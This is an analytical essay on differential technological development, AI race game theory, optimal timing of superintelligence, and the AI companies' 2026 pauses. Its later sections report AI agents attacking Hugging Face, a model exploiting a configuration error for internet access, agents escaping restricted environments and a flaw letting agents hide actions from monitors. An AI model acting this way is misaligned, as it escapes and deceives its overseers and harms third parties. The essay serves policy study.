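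Buterin finds one objection from AI safety researchers especially compelling. They argue that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there isn't time to build all these defences, so somebody also has to slow down AI. His first remedy is legal liability for harm, which might extend to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks. If that weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that stopped it working unless three international bodies approved its use every week, and they could approve all the hardware or none. He regards both measures as stopgaps, because he expects a laptop to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier.

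### Safety features, defences and substitutes

Allan Dafoe, a co-author of Sandbrink's paper, gives examples of three kinds of protective technology in the 80,000 Hours interview.

| Kind | How it reduces risk | Dafoe's example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety feature | Makes the dangerous technology itself safer | Seatbelts | Makers or users can leave it out |
| Defence | Protects people whoever causes the danger | Vaccines | It may have to wait until the danger is known |
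| Substitute | Provides the same benefit with less danger | Wind and solar power | It has to compete on price and quality |

Dafoe says that people could have invented seatbelts before cars and had them ready when cars began to spread. An American inventor patented a belt for fastening a person to a fixed object in 1885, a year before Karl Benz patented his motor car. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, but in the early 1980s only about one American driver in seven wore a belt. Use rose sharply after states made it compulsory. Inventing seatbelts earlier would have saved few lives unless manufacturers had fitted them and drivers had worn them.

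Developing a defence doesn't require the cooperation of whoever causes the danger, but the defence may have prerequisites that keep it from coming first. Nobody can test a vaccine against a virus that doesn't exist yet. Researchers designed a Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence because they had already spent years on related viruses and on messenger RNA, the molecule the vaccine uses. When a defence depends on the danger it counters, it can't come first, but people can shorten the delay by preparing in advance.

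Substitutes are the most useful of the three against competition, since they reduce the advantage of using the dangerous technology. Dafoe also mentions Langdon Winner's claim that nuclear power favours authoritarian politics because it needs central control and tight security, while wind and solar power allow local control. The evidence for this seems poor, since France is a democracy that relies on nuclear power, and authoritarian China produces more solar power than any other country.

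It is hard to say whether people are speeding up defences. In January 2025 Buterin reported progress on open-source vaccines, indoor air quality and crowdsourced fact-checking, but he advocates speeding up defences and did not compare this progress with progress in ways of attacking people. 80,000 Hours reports that the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First created a programme inspired by his essay. The programme shows that some people are trying, but not that the defences will arrive sooner.

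Events in August 2025 gave mixed evidence about progress in defensive technologies. In a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found 54 of 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in software, and repaired 43 of them. Attackers can also use AI to find flaws, so the repairs are better evidence of a gain for defence. In the same month, the US health department cancelled 22 projects to develop messenger RNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. Tracking how quickly defenders fix new flaws and how quickly attackers exploit them, year by year, would be more informative than single events like these.

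### Dafoe's doubts

Dafoe thinks differential technological development is very important, and he considers work on AI safety an example of it. But he sees good reasons to doubt that people can usually do it. They have to find two technological paths that are both viable with some extra effort, and predict where each one leads, including the later technologies it makes possible. They also have to support something that companies wouldn't develop anyway.

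Finding even one viable path is difficult, because anybody who knows the next workable step in a technology can build a profitable business on it. This also makes it harder to contribute anything extra, since the more obviously a technology would work, the more likely some company is already developing it.

A funder who chooses a technology that isn't viable, or one that somebody else would have developed in time, only wastes her money, but a funder who chooses the more dangerous path can do harm. Suppose she has a 50 per cent chance of choosing a viable technology and a 30 per cent chance that nobody else would have developed it in time. She then has a 15 per cent chance of affecting the outcome. If she has a 60 per cent chance of having chosen the safer path, and choosing the more dangerous one does as much harm as the safer one does good, her expected gain is 0.15 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 3 per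 cent of the gain from a certain success. If her chance of choosing the safer path falls below 50 per cent, she does more harm than good on average.

These doubts are weakest when a technology clearly works but is hard to profit from. A company that cleans the air in a public building can't charge everyone who avoids an infection as a result. Volunteers maintain a lot of free software that large companies depend on, and few customers pay for its security. Buterin wants better ways to fund such public goods, and someone who funds them has less reason to fear that the market would have done the work anyway.

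Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, adds that the choice in AI is less stark than a choice between two separate paths. Companies already want their models to do what people ask, so safety researchers are trying to take that work further than the companies would. Dafoe agrees that safety research is a good bet overall, but he worries that it achieves less than it seems to, because companies would have done some of the same work anyway.

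### The case of human feedback

Dafoe's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI models to behave as people want. A language model that has learned only from internet text tends to continue whatever a user types, even when the user wants an answer. To correct this, developers ask people to pick the better of two answers, many times over. They train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the first model to produce answers that the second one rates highly.

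Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human comparisons. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI launched ChatGPT later that year.

Dafoe says that people motivated by safety developed the training of models with human feedback, and that this may have brought the technique forward by a few years. Without them, he guesses, it might have arrived two years later, when companies needed it to make usable products. OpenAI's result makes a short delay plausible, because a company could save a great deal of money if a small model pleased its customers as well as one a hundred times larger.

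The same result supports a more serious charge, which Wiblin raises, that safety researchers made things worse by speeding up the AI industry. He replies that nobody could build working advanced AI without some such method, so refusing to develop it would at best have caused a delay. That is a reasonable defence of having the method at all, but it doesn't answer the charge, because the critics wanted a delay.

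The charge depends on how much time people have between getting a safety method and facing a dangerous system. If researchers bring the method forward by two years and dangerous systems by six months, people gain a year and a half, but they lose a year if dangerous systems arrive three years sooner. Nobody knows how much human feedback sped up dangerous systems. ChatGPT attracted enormous investment in AI, but it also drew attention and money to safety research.

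Speeding up a technology even slightly can matter if the timing is right. Suppose a dangerous kind of AI will arrive in 2035, and researchers can bring any safety method forward by two years. A method that companies would have produced in 2032 would be ready in time anyway, and one they would have produced in 2040 would still arrive three years late. The researchers make the difference only if companies would have produced the method between 2035 and 2037.

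Dafoe therefore recommends looking for safety work that the market would not do "in time", such as studying deception. Companies have little commercial reason to develop a reliable way to detect an AI that hides its aims, since today's products may work well enough without it, but deception could appear suddenly in more capable systems. He makes a similar case for teaching AI systems to cooperate with each other and with people. Wiblin doubts that this needs special effort, since an agent that can't cooperate is bad at its job. Dafoe accepts that companies will develop some of this skill by default, but he wants more of it earlier.

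### When a delay improves the odds

People can also try to delay the dangerous technology itself. Suppose that AI carries a one-time 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that if it goes well it ends all other risks of catastrophe, which would otherwise total 0.2 per cent a year. If $b$ is the yearly background risk, $r_0$ is the risk from launching AI now and $r_T$ is the risk from launching it after $T$ years, waiting improves the chance of survival only if

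$$(1-b)^T(1-r_T) > 1-r_0$$

For a ten-year delay, the condition becomes 0.998^10 × (1 − $r_{10}$) > 0.9. Since 0.998^10 is about 0.980, the AI risk has to fall below about 8.2 per cent, or below 5.4 per cent for a 25-year delay. If the delay is longer than about 53 years, even perfectly safe AI would not make up for the risk of waiting.

The answer also depends on whether AI really ends the background risk.

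| Background risk after AI arrives | A ten-year delay helps if it gets the AI risk below |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| 0.1% a year | 9.1% |
| Still 0.2% a year | 10% |
| 0.3% a year | 10.9% |

These figures compare the chances of surviving the same period, including the ten years of waiting. If AI leaves the background risk unchanged, people face that risk whether they wait or not, so any reduction in the AI risk makes waiting worthwhile. If AI adds to the background risk, a delay can help even if AI itself becomes slightly more dangerous. But if weaker AI systems raise the background risk to 1 per cent a year during the wait, and full AI would then end it, the delay helps only if the AI risk falls below 0.5 per cent.

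This reasoning considers only humanity's survival. About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 0.76 per cent of the world's population each year. If successful AI would prevent nearly all these deaths, delaying it also makes a person alive today more likely to die before it arrives. At that death rate, a ten-year delay improves an average person's chance of living to see successful AI only if the AI risk falls from 10 per cent to below about 0.9 per cent. For a healthy 20-year-old with a 0.07 per cent chance of dying each year, the AI risk has to fall below 7.5 per cent. For an old person with a 5 per cent chance of dying each year, no reduction is enough.

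*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* asks when to stop waiting. It assumes that AI becomes safer at a constant rate $a$, in which case waiting is worthwhile until the AI risk has fallen to

$$r^* = \frac{b}{a+b}$$

If the AI risk falls by about 10 per cent of its current value each year and the background risk is 0.2 per cent, the best time to launch is when the AI risk reaches about 2 per cent. Starting from 10 per cent, that takes 16 years. But a government that fears a 1 per cent chance each year of being destroyed in a war would launch when the AI risk reaches 9.1 per cent, after one year.

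The model's author therefore warns that sharing a safety technique could increase the danger, by making AI safe enough for a frightened government to launch but not safe enough for humanity as a whole. For example, a technique that cut the risk from 12 to 8 per cent would lead this government to launch immediately. Without the technique, however, the government in the model would still launch within three years, at a risk of 9.1 per cent. Sharing the technique therefore makes things worse only if something would have stopped the government during those three years.

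### Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people already alive. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. People now have about 40 years left on average, and he estimates that they would have about 1,400 if superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it immediately would then give a longer average life than never launching it if the risk of killing everyone, $x$, is below about 97 per cent, because $(1-x) \times 1400$ is then greater than 40.

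That threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. It would fall to 33 per cent if superintelligence extended the average remaining life only to 60 years. The threshold also assumes that the only alternative is never to launch. When Bostrom lets people wait while researchers make AI safer, he finds that the best delay is often a few months or years. The longest delays are justified when safety research progresses at an intermediate rate, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it useless.

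Bostrom expects researchers to make AI safer fastest just after somebody has built a system capable of full superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself. He often recommends reaching that point quickly and then pausing before using the system widely. In some of his scenarios, even speeding up the earlier work is worthwhile. This strategy depends on a company being able to keep and test such a system safely. The intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in 2026 happened during testing, which is a reason to doubt that a pause after the system exists would be as safe as it is in his model.

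The calculation also exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. To get an average of 40 more years of life, Bostrom assumes that everybody has the same 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies that less than 1 per cent of people die each year, because most people are not old. A delay of a few years would lead to roughly a third as many deaths as his model implies, although the difference shrinks over longer delays as today's population ages.

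Bostrom accepts that better medicine could change how long people should wait for superintelligence. If they became confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years even without superintelligence, they might do best to wait 50 years for AI to become much safer, since most of them would still be alive. Anti-ageing medicine before superintelligence is therefore another preferred order of arrival, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is.

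Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's position is more qualified. In a note to the paper's online version, Bostrom says he had planned a second analysis focused on reducing the risk of extinction, but set it aside. In a comment on the paper, he adds that he would not argue that it is correct to consider only existing people. Anyone who gives much weight to future generations should accept longer delays, as the earlier survival calculation suggests.

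Bostrom also considers what to do when nobody knows how dangerous a system is. In his model, a system's probability of failing each safety test equals its true risk. The chance of passing five tests in a row is 3 per cent for a system with a 50 per cent risk, 33 per cent for one with a 20 per cent risk and 59 per cent for one with a 10 per cent risk. The tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. Bostrom therefore recommends deciding in advance how to respond to each result instead of fixing a launch date, but this helps only if the people in charge are willing and able to wait when a system fails.

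## How belief in inevitability affects AI races and pauses

People who build a technology they consider dangerous often say that if they don't build it, somebody else will. The factual premise of this argument is that the technology would arrive at nearly the same time without them. The moral premise is that people bear little responsibility for doing what somebody else would have done anyway.

Barnett and colleagues go further and write that "the only real choice" is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to start it. But inevitability alone is no reason to hasten something. Death is inevitable, and doctors still try to postpone it. Barnett and colleagues therefore add that automating all jobs would be good, because it would create abundance and medical cures that could greatly lengthen billions of lives. Their case for acceleration depends on this second claim, since someone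 who agreed that automation was inevitable but expected it to go badly should want to delay it.

### Testing the two premises

Suppose three companies are about to build the same AI system: A in January, B in March and C in May. If only A withdraws, the system arrives two months late, and if only B or only C withdraws, it still arrives in January. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing alone would make little difference. But if all three stop, nobody has the system until one of them restarts or a fourth company catches up. So even when the claim is true of each company, it is a poor argument against a law or agreement that binds them all.

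The example also shows that a pause by one company delays the first arrival only by the length of the pause or by the company's lead, whichever is shorter. The AI Futures Project judged that the leading company was at most two months ahead at the end of 2025. With that lead, even closing for good would have delayed the most advanced systems by only about two months.

This calculation ignores the companies' effects on each other. If A closes, B may speed up by gaining A's engineers and customers, but it may also slow down because it can no longer learn from A's products and papers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, says he thinks Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so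 slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. If he is right, the leaders are less replaceable than the size of their lead suggests.

The moral premise fails in simple cases. Each soldier in a firing squad of ten can say that the prisoner would have died even if he hadn't fired, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody killed the prisoner. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a harder case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist, opposes chemical weapons but could get a job developing them. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the job and make faster progress. Someone who judges acts only by their results should tell George to accept. Williams thought this reasoning ignored George's special responsibility for his own actions.

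Even if only results matter, a company's replaceability reduces its credit as much as its blame. If it brings automation forward by two months, it is responsible for only two months of extra harm and two months of extra cures.

George's case also separates "somebody will build it" from "somebody worse will build it". The second argument assumes that it matters who builds it. Amodei (2026) makes this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he writes that declining to build AI may simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". He also hopes for a "race to the top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices. As evidence, he says that companies almost always become more interested in a practice when recruits who turned them down say it attracted them to Anthropic.

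The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also induces its rivals to race to superintelligence. A careful company may reduce risk by leading and increase it by speeding up the race, so whether it should take part depends on which effect is larger. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if a careless company leads and 8 per cent if a careful one does, but the careful company's participation leaves the world one year less for safety research. If that year would have cut the risk by three percentage points, the careful company should have stayed out, because the risk would have been 7 per cent even with the careless company leading. If the year would have cut the risk by only one point, to 9 per cent, the careful company was right to take part.

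### How expecting a race can start one

The belief that others will build a technology can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose two sides each choose whether to hold back or race. The table shows what one side gets.

| Own choice | Other side holds back | Other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, first game | 2 | 1 |
| Race, second game | 4 | 1 |

Let $p$ be the chance that the other side holds back. Restraint then pays $3p$ on average. In the first game, racing pays $2p + (1-p)$, or $1 + p$, so restraint is better if

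$$3p > 1 + p, \quad \text{that is, if } p > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

In what game theorists call a stag hunt, both sides like mutual restraint best, but each will race if it thinks the other probably will. If each side puts the chance that the other will hold back at 60 per cent, both hold back. If speeches about an unstoppable race lower that estimate to 40 per cent, both race and the prediction comes true.

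The second game is the prisoner's dilemma. The expected payoff from racing is $4p + (1-p)$, or $1 + 3p$, which is always one more than the payoff from restraint. Reassurance doesn't help, because a side that feels sure of the other's restraint still does better by racing, so the two sides have to change the payoffs. A fine of more than 1 for racing would make restraint better whatever the other side did. If inspectors caught only half of the racers, the fine would have to be more than 2.

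Two sides that play the second game repeatedly can also cooperate without fines if each threatens to race forever once the other races. With these payoffs, the threat can work if the chance of another round is at least one third. It stops working if both sides believe that whoever wins the next round wins permanently, as many people expect of superintelligence.

What happens to the winner largely determines which game describes AI. A company that keeps training while its rivals pause gains customers and investors, which resembles the second game. But it gains very little by winning if it loses control of its own system. Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on the people who built them. He calls this an extreme difference from nuclear weapons, which seldom endanger the country that owns them. If the danger lowers the payoff from mutual racing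 in the first game from 1 to −1, restraint is better at every value of $p$.

Fear of losing, by contrast, raises the trust a side needs before it holds back. If holding back against a racer is worth −3 instead of 0, a side in the first game should hold back only if it is more than 80 per cent sure the other will too. Two governments could therefore trust each other equally and still choose differently, because one mostly fears its rival and the other mostly fears the technology.

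### The race with Germany

The Allied atomic project is the best-known case of people building a weapon because they thought an enemy would build it first. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that atomic bombs might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized.

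Germany had a uranium project, but in 1942 its army concluded that a bomb was unlikely to be ready in time to affect the war. The physicists continued with modest funding and never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. The United States employed well over 100,000 people on its project. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos soon afterwards, when he learned that the Germans had given up. Nearly everyone else stayed, and the first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

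The claim that Germany would build the bomb first unless the United States did was reasonable in 1939 but turned out to be false. The belief in a race was enough to get the bomb built, although only one side was racing. The United States kept working after it learned that Germany was not racing, partly because it was still at war with Japan and partly because the bomb was nearly finished. A government that intends to race only if its rival does therefore needs to find out early whether its rival is racing.

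The Allied bomb project also sped up the Soviet one. After Hiroshima, Stalin turned a small effort into an urgent one, and his scientists copied the American design. Some country would probably have built a bomb eventually, but without the wartime fear of Germany, the first one might well have come years later.

An important difference between this case and AI is that everyone knows rival AI companies exist, because they sell their models to the public. But outsiders can't observe whether these companies would hold back if others did.

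### Race rhetoric and talk of inevitability

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguish the risks of talking about an AI race from the risks of having one. Talk of a race can make governments fearful and less willing to cooperate, and so help start one. Once a race has started, competitors have a reason to neglect safety, and the risk of conflict may grow. They urge researchers to describe AI in ways that encourage collaboration.

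The "missile gap" supports their worry. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By the end of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful, fewer than the United States. The Americans still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union then built a larger force. The two countries would surely have competed anyway, so nobody can say how many of those missiles were built because of the false alarm.

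Critics have made similar complaints about Amodei. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* objects that his June 2026 essay treats cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that shuts autocracies out of its supply chains. His September plan combines talks with China on safety with continued limits on the chips it can buy. In the first game, these two measures work against each other. The limits protect an American lead, which makes it safer for the United States to hold back, but they also give China a reason to think the Americans intend to win.

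Others object to talk of inevitability in general. In The Convivial Society's *Resistance Is Futile*, L. M. Sacasas argues that such talk shuts down thought and deliberation, since people who believe an outcome is certain see nothing left to decide. He thinks it most often comes from commercial self-interest. He also quotes the writer Siobhan Lyons, who says that accepting a supposedly inevitable future helps to create a "self-fulfilling prophecy". The critic Evgeny Morozov, whom he also quotes, calls the attitude "technological defeatism" and says that it hides the available routes to reform.

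Sacasas's main example is Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a small built-in display. The chief executive of the software company Evernote predicted that within three years he would never look at the world without such glasses, but Google Glass flopped. Its failure is good evidence that people in the industry overstate how soon the public will adopt a product. It is weaker evidence against inevitability, since companies now sell smart glasses by the million. A prediction can also be true even if somebody profits from it, although the profit is a good reason to ask for evidence.

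Dafoe's reply to such critics is that reformers need an accurate picture of what they can change, and this applies here too. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he cites the German and Japanese economies, which returned to their pre-war paths within a decade of the Second World War, despite the destruction. Rivals could similarly cancel out a company's pause in AI research by taking its customers, or strengthen the pause by joining it.

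Dafoe's position conflicts with Sacasas's less than it seems to. A claim that some things are fixed can help people deliberate if it also identifies what they can still change. Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology, but they end their essay by inviting software engineers to apply for a job and help "accelerate the inevitable".

### The pauses of 2026

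In 2026 several AI companies said they wanted to slow down, which tests whether belief in a race prevents restraint. By early December they had changed their own schedules by weeks, and the public appeals had had very little effect.

| Event | Effect on timing | Effect on order |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | About two weeks for some training | Some safety work moved ahead of training |
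| OpenAI's September pause | Less than two weeks | Security repairs came before further training |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | None visible | None visible |
| Amodei's September essay | None directly | Slight: outside evaluators started work at Anthropic |
| President Trump's refusal to brake | None, as no legal limits existed to remove | None |
| US–China dialogue | None so far | None so far |
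| Anthropic's November delay | At least six weeks for one model | More security work before training |
| Kokotajlo's Plan A | None: a proposal | None: a proposal |

OpenAI acted first, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. The next day Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the industry to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He acknowledged that the comparison was imperfect because the companies had no formal agreement. He also mentioned "pacing the frontier", the name of an open letter on slowing AI development. The letter was not binding, but it gave the campaign a slogan that Amodei adopted in September.

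OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research separately reported a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

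These pauses were too short to have much effect on when powerful AI arrives. But they did change the order of events, since the repairs came before the next stage of training instead of after it. This is differential technological development on a very small scale, and OpenAI did it without any promise that its competitors would wait.

Anthropic delayed longer, postponing pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller experiments continued, which will make up some of the lost time, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before researchers may use a new model to help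 build the next one.

Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. If that is true, the delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pauses, which followed embarrassing failures. But if Anthropic was two weeks ahead of its nearest rival, its six-week delay would hold back the most advanced systems by only two weeks, unless the rival slowed down too.

### Amodei's change of position

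In January, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) called humanity's passage into an age of powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". The essay also rejected the idea of inevitable doom as false and self-fulfilling. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) said that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had so far concentrated on modest measures such as transparency laws and export controls because nothing more seemed possible. By September, Amodei was arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly.

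His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and that the Hugging Face attack had shown how a swarm of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, if similarly misaligned, could take over the entire internet. He still rejects stopping altogether, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable" in November. He therefore thinks that powerful AI is coming but that people can influence when it arrives, and these two beliefs are compatible.

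Amodei's explanation for not supporting a slowdown earlier is less convincing. He says the idea "made little sense" in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, and he compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good argument about experiments on models, but lawmakers needed time too. In June Amodei himself complained that Congress can take several years to act, and a delay in 2023 would have given it some of that time.

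He now thinks that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The pauses of 2026 happened at different companies, and even added together they total a few months at most.

### Why agreement did not produce a joint slowdown

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. In the first game, a public promise like this might have been enough to let everyone hold back. Huamani and Chan (2026) pointed out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that competition, profit and President Trump were obstacles. Anthropic and OpenAI were also planning to sell shares to the public, although OpenAI had postponed its sale.

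On 30 November the heads of several companies repeated their appeals. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that there were no new laws or real enforcement eleven weeks after the first essay. Amodei now wants Congress to consider a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new model to develop the next, and he says only a legal requirement can ensure that everyone complies. This suggests he thinks the companies are in something like the second game, where promises are not enough.

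David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb fixed costs of regulation that small ones can't. This worry is reasonable for audits, but it applies less to the waiting period, which would mainly affect the few companies able to build such models.

Trump has said the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, though he added that people have to be careful with it. His opposition to controls left each company to bear the disadvantages of its own restraint, though it didn't speed up any particular system.

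### Negotiating with China

Many Americans who oppose a slowdown argue that China would continue regardless. In September the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists its aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing models, keeping human judgement in control, and creating a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. In November Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but they left this out of their written statements. None of these measures limits how fast either country develops AI, but they may make each side a little more confident about the other, which matters if the first game describes the race correctly.

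Kokotajlo and his colleagues propose a much stronger agreement in *AI 2040: Plan A*. The United States and China would ban runaway cycles of AI improving AI and verify each other's compliance, delaying superintelligence until 2040 instead of letting it arrive within a few years. They say verification is feasible because about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres, and verification equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new one. They think a secret project that relied on smuggled chips would fall too far behind to matter.

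Plan A would change the order of events as well as their dates. Kokotajlo complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, and would prefer them to automate AI research last. The plan would also allow AI to reach the level of top human experts in the 2030s and then hold it there while researchers worked on safety.

If the agreement collapsed, however, the race would restart with far more computing power. If computing power tripled every year, there would be 81 times as much after four years as at the start. Kokotajlo therefore wants the two countries to destroy any data centres built under the deal if the deal fails, though a government that had just abandoned it would have strong reason to refuse. He and his colleagues put the chance of anything like Plan A at 5 to 20 per cent, and he thinks that even then the risk of total catastrophe would be about 15 per cent.
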